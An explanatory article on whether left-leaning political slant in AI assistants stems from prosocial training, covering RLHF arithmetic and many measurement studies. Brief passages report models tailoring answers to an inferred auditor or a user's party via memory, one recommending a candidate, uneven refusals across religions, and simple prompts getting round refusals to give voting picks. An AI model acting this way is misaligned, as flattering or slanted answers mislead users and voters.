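# Is political slant in AI assistants a byproduct of training them to be prosocial?

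## What is political slant, and how could training produce it?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it. Developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out requests. Political slant is a systematic tendency in a model's answers to favour one political side's positions, framing or arguments. Most tests of the leading assistants find a left-leaning slant. For instance, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 7,434 Americans and found that the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval from the liberal side of an issue than from the conservative side, while those of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, won nearly equal approval from both. Developers also train assistants to be prosocial, meaning helpful,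 harmless and honest. Researchers disagree about whether the slant is a side effect of those aims or comes from somewhere else.

Answers about the death penalty show what a slant looks like. Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth asked 24 models whether the United States should keep or abolish it, and Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes two of the answers. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba favored abolition, on the grounds that execution allows no second chance and that ending it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". Its answer left out victims' families and deterrence, and the people who rated it perceived it as left-leaning. A Google model, which the researchers had instructed to be neutral, gave strong arguments for both sides and ended by saying that "states remain divided on its use". Even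 if every sentence in both answers is true, they differ in whether they reach a verdict and in what they leave out.

A single answer like Alibaba's does not establish a slant, because a slant has to be systematic. A model that recommended abolition here but took the conservative side on gun control and school vouchers would be opinionated. People might reasonably object to that, but its answers together would not favour a party.

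### Opinions, disputed facts and unequal treatment

Complaints about political bias in AI run together three kinds of behaviour, and they need separate treatment because they may have separate causes.

An assistant can take a side on a value question, one that calls for a judgement about what ought to happen. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" with a request for the current immigration rate. Only the first can be answered with support, opposition or neutrality. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) treats a model as biased when it presents political opinions as its own, or when its coverage is one-sided even though several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for only one of them. The Alibaba answer would be biased in both ways.

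An assistant that states a fact one party disputes, such as that climate change is occurring, will sound partisan to some users. If that counted as slant, an assistant would be slanted whenever it corrected a party's false belief, so it seems better to exclude well-supported factual statements from the definition. Stray and colleagues distinguish favouring carbon taxes, which is a matter of values, from whether climate change is occurring, which is a matter of fact. But an answer about carbon taxes has to draw on facts about warming and household bills, and the choice of facts can favour a side. OpenAI notes that bias may appear through selective evidence or framing even when each fact is correct. Surveys of perceived slant have trouble separating slant from accurate statements that sound partisan. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers behind the death penalty comparison, told Harrison that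 what users think is neutral may not be factually correct, and that a just-the-facts tone might come across as bias.

Unequal treatment of the two sides' requests is harder to see, since it may involve no opinion. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same request for criticism of Christianity and of Islam. It criticized Christianity under ten headings, from institutional abuse to political authoritarianism. For Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack", offered criticism of particular laws and movements, and added reminders that Muslims are diverse. A reader who saw only the reply about Islam might find it reasonable. The asymmetry is visible only when the two replies are compared, which is why Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as answering matched requests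 from opposing political sides with equal quality and willingness. A model that gave three detailed paragraphs for one party's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's would score low.

An assistant's stance on an issue can differ from how it treats each side. Phan and colleagues observe that a person who says "I hate cats" has no bias against cats if they dislike all animals equally. By the same reasoning, an assistant with a firm view on abortion could still write equally good speeches for both campaigns, while one that never gives an opinion could always write a better speech for the same campaign.

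### From text prediction to assistant

Training begins with text prediction. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The procedure does not require replies to be helpful, harmless or honest. Given a question about the death penalty, a base model might continue with an essay for abolition, an angry letter against abolition or a list of further questions, depending on what its training text makes likely. Developers can influence the model at this stage mainly through their choice of text, for example by filtering out dangerous material.

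In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects instructions paired with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. The examples teach prosocial objectives by showing an assistant completing a task (helpfulness), declining to write abuse (harmlessness), or correcting a false premise (honesty). They can also teach political stances, even when nobody chose them for their politics. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same Llama base model on each of two popular collections meant to teach general instruction-following. WildChat, which consists of real users' conversations with the older model GPT-3.5, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points.

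In preference training, the later tuning stage, the developer pushes the model towards answers that raters preferred. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. The developer then adjusts the assistant to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the model it started as. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. A tuned model is a base model that has gone through SFT, and usually preference training too.

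At this stage, the prosocial objectives become reasons to prefer one answer over another. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) describes how, in practice, harmlessness becomes policies against hate speech, harassment, misinformation and exclusionary content, while honesty often means agreeing with the best available evidence or expert consensus. Helpfulness means doing what the user wanted, which can conflict with harmlessness when the user wants a polemic. A developer can also reward political balance directly. Anthropic has trained Claude towards written character traits, one of which is that nobody should be able to identify the model as conservative or liberal.

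### The arithmetic of preference training

RLHF approximates a calculation with an exact solution, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out. For any answer to a given question:

tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

Here exp is the exponential function, and β is the weight on reward, as against the penalty for leaving the starting model. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": after the multiplication, one divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. (Some papers attach β to the penalty instead. Bhatia and colleagues do so in their formula for RLHF, where a large β therefore holds the model still.)

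Suppose a base model, asked about the death penalty, gives a left-leaning answer half the time and a right-leaning answer the other half. The reward model scores the left-leaning answer 0.5 higher, and β is 2. Training then multiplies the left-leaning answer's probability by exp(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72, relative to the right-leaning answer's. The weights become 1.36 and 0.50, so the trained model gives the left-leaning answer 73% of the time (1.36 / 1.86). If the base model had started at 60/40, the weights would be 1.63 and 0.40, and the left-leaning answer would rise to 80%.

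| Starting split, left/right | Reward advantage of the left answer | Split after preference training (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.5 | 73/27 |
| 60/40 | 0.5 | 80/20 |
| 60/40 | 0 | 60/40 |
| 60/40 | −0.2 | 50/50 |

A trained model's slant depends on both the base model and the reward. A reward with no political content leaves an existing lean in place, and removing the lean takes a reward that favours the other side. Bhatia and colleagues found something close to the first case in two widely used preference datasets. The chosen and rejected answers differed mostly in style and hardly in stance, and training on them barely changed the stances set by SFT. When the researchers built artificial pairs that differed in stance, DPO shifted the model's answers substantially, but the standard RLHF algorithm still moved them very little. They attribute the small shift to the penalty, and loosening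 it allowed larger shifts.

Raters' preference for a compassionate tone could produce a reward advantage of 0.5 for the left-leaning answer, even if their opinions about the death penalty played no part. If answers arguing for abolition tend to sound more compassionate than answers arguing against it, a reward model that learns to score compassion highly will also tend to score the left-leaning answers higher.

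The "base" in the formula is whatever model enters preference training. That model has normally been through SFT, so the example answers have already altered the starting split. Developers also usually build the reward model from a language model, and Christian and colleagues found that the values of ten leading reward models varied with the language model each was built on. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. In the researchers' own experiments, mitigating the difference between the two families took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Love and freedom are not party positions, but the result means that the text a model first learned from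 can affect the reward as well as the starting split.

### Four explanations and what they predict

The slant might come from the training text. If books, news and web pages contain more left-wing arguments than right-wing ones, or more fluent ones, the base model will lean left before anyone tunes it, and a reward that favors neither side will preserve the lean. Hagendorff rejects this account, citing earlier studies to argue that the bias seems to enter after the text-prediction stage.

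Political slant might instead come from the people who write example answers, rate them and draft the guidelines. They could favor their own side's conclusions without meaning to, much as a teacher might give a higher grade to an essay they agree with. If another model wrote the examples, its stances take the place of a human writer's.

A third possibility is that partisan positions correlate with the prosocial objectives, so training a model for the objectives also moves it toward the positions. One version of this argument uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Hagendorff points out that training for harmlessness draws on care and fairness, which liberals stress, while developers don't comparably instruct models to honour authority or tradition. Training for honesty could have a similar effect, since an honest model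 would affirm facts that mainly one party disputes. Hagendorff goes further, arguing that a harmless and honest model must lean left, but the correlation could be real without being unavoidable.

Finally, the slant might partly come from how it is measured. Many studies use a forced-choice test, a questionnaire that makes the model agree or disagree and leaves no room for a balanced answer. A model that would set out both sides in conversation has to pick one, and its choice may depend on the wording. Hagendorff concedes that much of this research has poor methods, but finds the number of studies reporting a left-wing bias convincing. That number strengthens the case only if the studies don't share the same flaw, and for a long time many of them did.

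| Explanation | When the slant appears | On which issues | Across companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | In the base model, before tuning | Wherever the text is one-sided, whether or not harm is at stake | Similar, if developers use much the same text |
| Writers and raters | During SFT or preference training; it changes when the people change | Wherever these people hold strong views, on taxes as readily as on hate speech | Different, unless companies share staff, guidelines or data |
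| Correlation with prosocial objectives | During training for harmlessness or honesty, even without political examples | Those that involve harm to vulnerable groups or facts one party disputes | Similar wherever the objectives are similar |
| Artefact of measurement | In some test formats and not in others | Those where the wording pushes towards an answer | Scores vary more with the test than with the company |

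Comparing models across companies is the weakest of these tests. A shared lean fits the training-text account and the prosocial account equally well. It could also arise if developers tuned their models on one another's outputs. Anyone who tunes a model on WildChat, for example, is training it on GPT-3.5's responses.

Predictions about particular issues also need care. Training against harm should produce a marked liberal lean on hate speech, yet Stray and colleagues found that most models' default answers on whether the First Amendment should protect it did better with the conservative side. This seems to count against the prosocial account, but training for honesty may have offset training against harm on this question, because American law does protect most hate speech and an assistant that accurately said so would please conservatives.

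More than one explanation can be right at once, and the tuning formula shows how to measure how much each contributes. The contributions add when expressed in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the left answer's probability to the right answer's. In the example that went from 60/40 to 80/20, the starting model contributed about 0.4 and the reward contributed 1.0, so a little under a third of the final lean was there before preference training began. To make the same division for a real assistant, researchers need access to the model at each stage of its training.

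## How strongly do today's assistants lean, and how is it measured?

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six AI assistants political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, and one contained only right-leaning arguments. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the other 7%.

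The remaining four models fell in between. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave left-only answers 70% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 43% and xAI's Grok 4.3 40%. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including an exclusively right-leaning one on trans rights that matched Elon Musk's public position, but it still gave more left-only answers than right-leaning ones. The oddest result came from Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on Christian values and conservative principles. Half of Arya's answers were left-only, and it gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have tried to build a conservative model and failed, or something in the test may have pushed every model towards left-only answers.

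### Rerunning the Washington Post test

The Post had instructed the model to answer every question in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level, without using the first person or giving the essay a title. Thirty words leave room for a position and perhaps one reason. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an article on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and then removed the constraints in steps.

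| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication, same instructions | Similar to the Post's | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit accounts for much of the drop. The effect of the other instructions is more surprising, since none of them mentions politics. When the replication tested them one at a time, the ban on a title seemed to matter more than the reading level, but the difference was within the margin of error. If the difference is real, it may be because the word "essay" suggests a piece that argues for one side.

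The last row of the table depends on which questions belong in a test of partisan slant. One of the Post's questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. The Post counted "no" as the left-leaning position, although most Republicans would presumably also say no. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, that it could strengthen the American economy, and the Post scored this as balance. The replication kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This filter seems reasonable, though a different threshold would have given a different percentage.

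The Post's scoring can also miss a slant. One commenter on the replication objected that a model could mention both sides every time, always side with the left, and still be scored as perfectly balanced. The replication therefore had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the answers for their overall leaning, considering the framing, the weight given to each side's evidence and the final recommendation. Without the Post's instructions or the fringe questions, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were still at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5% were solidly left. For Claude, 15.8% were centre-left and none were further left. The Post's 80% was therefore roughly right about how often GPT-5.5 leans left, but badly wrong about how one-sided its answers are when nobody restricts their length.

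These finer scores come from AI judges made by the same two companies as the models being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 178 of the Post's 180 labels, but deciding whether an answer mentions both sides is easier than deciding how far it leans. Andrew Hall of Stanford argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that companies should not rely on their own models to grade bias, because AI ratings of slant often differ from what Americans perceive in the same text.

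### What readers perceive

Hall's alternative is to ask people, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) did in *Measuring Perceived Slant*. They collected answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and showed them in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments. Respondents perceived nearly all the models as significantly left-leaning, and one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics. The death penalty answers from Alibaba and Google came from this study.

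Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-wing slant, Republicans in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in the models of seven. Republicans perceived a stronger slant, but on 18 of the 30 questions, respondents from both parties perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Perception would be an unreliable measure if people simply saw bias against their own side, but that would not easily explain these results, because Democrats would then have reported a right-wing slant.

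The perceived slant could still be a reaction to accurate statements that sound liberal. Westwood and colleagues doubt this because their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts cannot settle. Their argument is stronger for school vouchers or the death penalty than it would be for climate science.

Harrison reports that respondents perceived the slant of OpenAI's models as four times that of Google's, which were the least slanted overall. Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral, while xAI's had the second-strongest left slant. When the researchers repeated the exercise on models available by late summer 2025, Grok scored as the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only major model that did not score as noticeably left-leaning. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models in that round.

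Grok's position has changed. Stray and colleagues surveyed Americans in 2026 and found that the two political sides approved of its answers nearly equally. This need not conflict with the earlier result, because xAI has released new versions since then and approval differs from perceived slant. A year-old rating of "Grok" or "ChatGPT" may be a poor guide to the current model.

### Role-play, Swedish politics and real accounts

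Assistants tend to answer policy questions carefully, so some researchers look for slant indirectly. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) puts eight models through 20 role-play scenarios. In one, the model's city declares itself a sanctuary city and a friend says that they must protect their neighbours. Each scenario has four stages of increasing pressure: a first reaction, a choice between conflicting loyalties, a deadline, and a response to the negative consequences of the choice. Three AI judges score the replies on ten traits, five counted as liberal and five as conservative, and a weighted sum places each model between −100 (right) and +100 (left).

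Seven of the eight models averaged between 25 and 39. The paper gives three different scores for Grok: −22.7 in the text, −7.81 in a table of overall scores and −17.84 in a table of traits. Only −7.81 fits the significance test reported alongside it, which found no reliable difference from zero. With 20 scenarios and a standard deviation of about 31, either of the other two scores would have been significant. The other models' scores also differ between the tables (Llama's drops from 38.64 to 22.33 and Gemini's from 28.43 to 14.18), so the ranking is not very reliable.

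Zero also does not mean neutral on this scale. Khetan and Khetan gave their judges a deliberately balanced reply as a check, and it scored +15.5. The choice of traits probably explains much of this. "Nuanced pragmatism", which means weighing competing values, counts towards the left, and "moral certainty" counts towards the right, so considering both sides moves a reply's score to the left. Measured from 15.5, the seven left-leaning models are 9 to 23 points left of balance in the first table. In the second, they range from about 1 point right of balance to 12 points left.

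The models' answers to individual scenarios don't consistently match one party's positions either. Claude opposed a $25 minimum wage, while GPT supported it. DeepSeek opposed a carbon tax. All eight models supported letting speakers with "extreme views" give a talk, and each mostly opposed teaching gender theory in elementary school.

A lean also depends on where the centre is. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports a test of six models by a team led by Chalmers University of Technology before Sweden's 2026 election. The models carried out 77 kinds of writing task, from analyses to opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 issues. The team classified just over 148,000 texts as for, against or neutral on each issue and compared them with the parties' positions. The models favoured no single party and usually ended up near the middle of Swedish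 politics. Grok was the exception, deviating strongly on migration, crime and gender. GPT stood out for its mostly neutral, balanced texts.

Americans rated this same family of GPT models as the most slanted. The different tasks and newer models may partly explain the difference in results, but the countries also differ. An assistant that defends publicly funded health care takes a side in the United States, but in most other rich countries conservatives also accept that position. In most research on this subject, "left-leaning" means left of the American centre.

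Another limitation of all these tests is that researchers sent the questions themselves, usually through the interface that companies provide for software developers. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project instead had 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races send the same political questions from their own accounts. They did so in the four days before the 2026 midterm elections, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans) without being told which setting had produced it.

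Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, which is a small shift, but some answers moved much further. One Michigan Democrat, whose main concern was the protection of democracy, asked about the Senate race. The judges scored ChatGPT's answer as neutral without memory, but with memory ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate and the judges scored the answer −3, the Democratic end of the scale. They found such recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The figures are preliminary, and the researchers designed the audit to isolate the effect of memory, so it is better evidence of how much the slant varies between users than of how large it is overall.

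In 2025, OpenAI applied its own bias test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, homework and computer code, so the share among answers to political questions could be many times higher.

### How forced-choice tests mislead

Much of the older evidence comes from forced-choice tests, especially the Political Compass Test, a free online quiz from 2001. It presents 62 statements, such as the claim that it is foolish to be proud of one's country of birth because nobody chooses it. For each one, the respondent must choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree. The test gives each response a hidden weight and adds the weights to produce two scores from −10 to +10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

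Multiple-choice tests of political slant have no option for "it depends". David Rozado, who has published several such tests of AI models, acknowledges in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) that forcing a model to choose from set responses does not accurately reflect how people typically use it. In 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor re-examined a widely shared paper on ChatGPT's liberal bias. As Willison recounts in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, they found that an open-ended question was far more likely to get an unbiased answer than the paper's multiple-choice format. The paper had also tested an older model than ChatGPT. Röttger and colleagues studied the reliability of these tests in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). The tests are useful only if a model's answers stay consistent when the questions are asked differently.

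An October 2026 test shows how far forcing a model to choose can magnify its lean. Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in the American midterms, race by race. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) quotes the instruction that followed: "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97% of the time, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 92% of the time. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

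Those percentages leave out refusals. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) gives the full counts for the main sample in *AI也有政黨傾向？*. Convovo asked each model about each of 479 races three times. Of GPT's 1,437 answers, 313 were refusals and 1,082 named a Democrat, or 75% of the total. Grok refused 375 times and named a Republican 952 times, or 66%. When Convovo switched off web search and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo changed both conditions at once, it is unclear which change made Grok refuse more often. With search on, Grok's results had included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, so its choices may partly reflect what it found.

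The consumer apps refused to answer the same question, and an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the test therefore did not show what ChatGPT users experience. The Princeton audit supports this objection, with only 2 recommendations in 576 answers. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get round the refusals and that the apps' recommendations then largely matched the earlier ones (Сизов, 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*). Both can be right, because the underlying lean exists but most users will rarely meet it as a voting recommendation.

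Even a complete count would measure only how consistently a model leans. A model that slightly favours Democrats in every race will pick the Democrat every time, just as a strongly partisan one would, so a score of 97% could reflect a mild or a strong preference.

### Testing the test

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's Political Compass score depends on how researchers administer the test. They gave the test to eight openly available models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families in 300 configurations each, varying the language, the wording of the instructions, and the labels and order of the answer options. To score the results, they reconstructed the test's hidden weights by submitting 372 sets of random answers to its website.

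Option order alone can make a model appear to have an ideology. A model that ignores the statements and always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social one, which looks markedly authoritarian. The researchers reversed the options and their labels in four combinations and averaged the results, so that a habit of picking a particular position cancels out and leaves the model at the centre. But a model at the centre may be moderate or may just be answering at random. The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre, and its answers pointed left exactly as often as chance would predict.

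The larger models still leaned left and libertarian after this averaging. In the largest Gemma model, 71% of answers to economic statements pointed left, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In the largest Qwen model, 67% did. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, which is smaller than the lean in a model like the second-largest Gemma, whose economic score was −2.73.

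In two further tests, neither asking for centrist answers nor letting models explain their answers removed the lean. When the researchers told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, its answers on economic statements became milder but not much more balanced. The share of "strongly" answers fell from 61% to 21%, while the share pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%. When the Qwen models could reason and write out an answer before choosing an option, their economic scores were 1.91 points further left than when they chose directly. That comparison rests on only 12 matching configurations per model, and the models still had to pick a side at the end.

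*Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026) reports a July 2026 test in which 15 of 16 leading models consistently landed on the left. The testers gave each model the same political quiz dozens of times, and reordering or rewording the questions barely changed the results. Unstable results were probably a bigger problem with older and smaller models than they are with current ones.

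Stable scores can still mislead if a model's answers depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models the Political Compass Test and two sets of Pew Research Center questions, changing only the asker's stated identity. Across 30,990 responses, the answers partly accommodated that identity, which researchers call sycophancy. They argue that even a questionnaire with no stated identity implies an asker, someone who audits AI models for bias, and that the usual left-wing score is partly tailored to that person. If so, a model's slant is a range that depends on who seems to be asking. The Princeton results fit this account, although the shift in real accounts was small.

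### The lean that remains

The criticisms undermine most of the precise numbers, but not the evidence of a lean. GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers can be 80% or 16% depending on the instructions and the choice of questions, so a percentage quoted without its test means very little. But readers from both American parties perceive the lean in ordinary prose answers. It also appears in GPT-5.5 after the replication removed everything objectionable about the Post's method, and in the larger Gemma and Qwen models across hundreds of variations of the quiz. On contested American value questions, most leading assistants lean left, usually mildly, and Grok's recent versions are the main exception.

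The differences between companies also remain, at least when one test covers them all. With identical questions and no instructions, 67% of GPT-5.5's answers in the replication were left of centre, compared with 16% of Claude's. Gemini was the most balanced model in the Post's test, and Google's models were the least slanted in the ratings by Westwood and colleagues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train their assistants to be helpful, harmless and honest, but their models clearly lean by different amounts, so those shared aims don't determine how much a model leans.

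That counts against the claim that a prosocial assistant must lean left by some set amount. It counts less strongly against the weaker claim that prosocial training pushes models to the left, because a developer can counteract that push. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid being identifiable as liberal or conservative, so Claude's milder lean could mean that its prosocial training had little political effect or that Anthropic mostly cancelled a large one, and the finished assistants would look the same either way.

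## Do models lean before they are tuned?

To find out what tuning contributes to the slant, researchers compare a base model with the tuned model built from it. They usually find that the base model scores near the political centre and the tuned model scores further left. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarises earlier work the same way. This pattern doesn't establish that the slant comes from tuning rather than the training text, because a base model that can't answer political questions will also score near the centre, and many of the base models in these studies could barely answer them.

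Outsiders cannot test the base models behind the current versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so the evidence comes from older commercial models and small open ones.

### Survey answers before and after tuning

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic made one of the earliest comparisons of models with different amounts of RLHF, using test questions written by a language model. Models with more RLHF expressed stronger political views, for example on gun rights. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) describes such views as typical of the political left.

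A model can give the usual liberal answer to every question and still not resemble liberals, because liberals disagree among themselves. Santurkar and colleagues therefore compared models with the full spread of opinion in 60 American demographic groups. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer. On a yes-or-no question, the match between a model and a group is 1 minus the difference between the model's probability of "yes" and the share of the group that said yes. If the model assigns "yes" a probability of 70% and 60% of the group said yes, the match is 0.90. The table shows the average match over all the questions.

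| Model | Type | Match with conservatives | Match with liberals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | Base | 0.810 | 0.798 | −0.012 |
| davinci | Base | 0.773 | 0.774 | +0.001 |
| j1-grande | Base | 0.800 | 0.786 | −0.014 |
| j1-jumbo | Base | 0.796 | 0.792 | −0.004 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Tuned | 0.780 | 0.788 | +0.008 |
| text-ada-001 | Tuned | 0.707 | 0.696 | −0.011 |
| text-davinci-001 | Tuned | 0.707 | 0.715 | +0.008 |
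| text-davinci-002 | Tuned | 0.748 | 0.767 | +0.019 |
| text-davinci-003 | Tuned | 0.683 | 0.721 | +0.038 |

All four base models matched moderates best, and three of them matched conservatives slightly better than liberals. Four of the five tuned models matched liberals better. The differences are small, and text-davinci-003 matched both groups less well than davinci did, with a drop of 0.053 for liberals and 0.090 for conservatives.

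The reason is that text-davinci-003 had come to typically give one option a probability above 99%. Its approval of Joe Biden was also above 99%, which no real group of Democrats would match, but its answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives. The base and tuned models also aren't exact before-and-after pairs. The companies published little about how they made them, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that j1-grande, which they count as a base model, may already have had some tuning.

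*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) offers another explanation of why base models resemble moderates. The researchers put 25 census questions to 43 models and found that the models favoured whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different answer orders, the base models gave nearly equal probability to every option, whatever the question. The census asks about things like sex and health insurance, which a language model doesn't have, but the pattern also held on the Pew opinion surveys.

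A model that guesses at random will best match whichever group is most evenly divided. On a yes-or-no question, its match is 0.95 with a group that splits 55 to 45, but only 0.70 with one that splits 80 to 20. The base models had seemed to represent moderates, poorer people, and Protestants and Catholics. In the Pew surveys, these were the ideological, income and religious groups whose answers came closest to an even spread.

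Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect the liberal shift after tuning could also be an artefact of answer order. This is less certain, because Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the answers reordered and reported that their results held. Even if the shift is real, nobody can say how far a model has moved, because its answers before tuning were guesses.

### Neutral, or unable to answer?

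The best-known evidence that base models are neutral has the same problem. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political quizzes, ten times each, to 24 chat models and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. On the Political Compass Test, the chat models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one, which is clearly left and libertarian. Most of the other quizzes also placed them left of centre, although most of them scored as centrists on the Nolan Test. The base models scored close to the centre, but so did answers Rozado picked at random.

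To get usable answers from the base models, Rozado ended the prompts with phrases such as "I select the answer:" and allowed up to ten attempts per question. Even so, 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11% for the chat models, some of which often refused to pick an option. Without the closing phrase and with slightly different settings, the base models' invalid share rose to 60%.

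GPT-3.5, which Rozado used to match each response to one of the quiz's options, probably misread many of the base models' responses that did count. In a sample he checked by hand, its matches agreed with his for 93% of the chat models' responses but only 56% of the base models'. Rozado calls the base-model results suggestive but inconclusive. He says the lean may come from the training text and become visible only after tuning, even if the tuning is politically neutral.

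A simple calculation shows how tuning could appear to create a slant that the base model already had. Suppose a base model picks the left-leaning answer 70% of the time when it responds to the content of a question, but it does so for only one question in five and otherwise answers at random. Its left-leaning share is then 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54%, which is hard to tell from neutral. If tuning teaches it to respond to the content 95% of the time and changes nothing else, the share rises to 69%.

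Decisiveness can have a similar effect, and may have had one in the midterm voting test. If tuning makes a model always choose its more likely answer, as text-davinci-003 nearly did, a 55% preference for the left-leaning answer on every question becomes 100%.

Which of these happened matters to anyone who wants to remove the slant. If the lean was already in the pretraining text, hiring different raters or rewriting the harmlessness guidelines would not remove its source.

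### Tests that base models can take

Base models are much better at continuing a document than at filling in a quiz, so some researchers test them for political slant by having them write. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024) compared news articles generated by base and tuned models, and only the tuned models showed a significant political shift. News is plentiful in training text, so a base model should be fairly good at imitating it, and this result is therefore better evidence of neutrality than a quiz score.

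Base models do show a lean in other kinds of writing. In 2025, Rozado had base and chat models write policy recommendations and commentary on public figures, and measured their slant in three ways. Rozado counted two-word phrases that one party in Congress uses much more than the other, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans. For the other two measures, GPT-4o mini judged whether the policy recommendations leaned left or right, and how positively the models wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists. Base models leaned left on all three measures, though much less than chat models. The same base models scored near the centre on three quizzes.

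This is the most direct evidence that quizzes hide a lean in base models. However, Rozado notes in another context that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may simply be more common in everyday English. If so, the phrase count would make a base model that wrote ordinary prose look slightly Democratic. The other two measures don't have this problem, but they depend on the judgement of a tuned OpenAI model. Incoherent passages may also have made the base models' lean look smaller than it is. In Rozado's combined ranking, every base model was closer to neutral than the least slanted chat model. If these measures are roughly right, the lean begins in the pretraining text and grows, or at least becomes more visible, with tuning.

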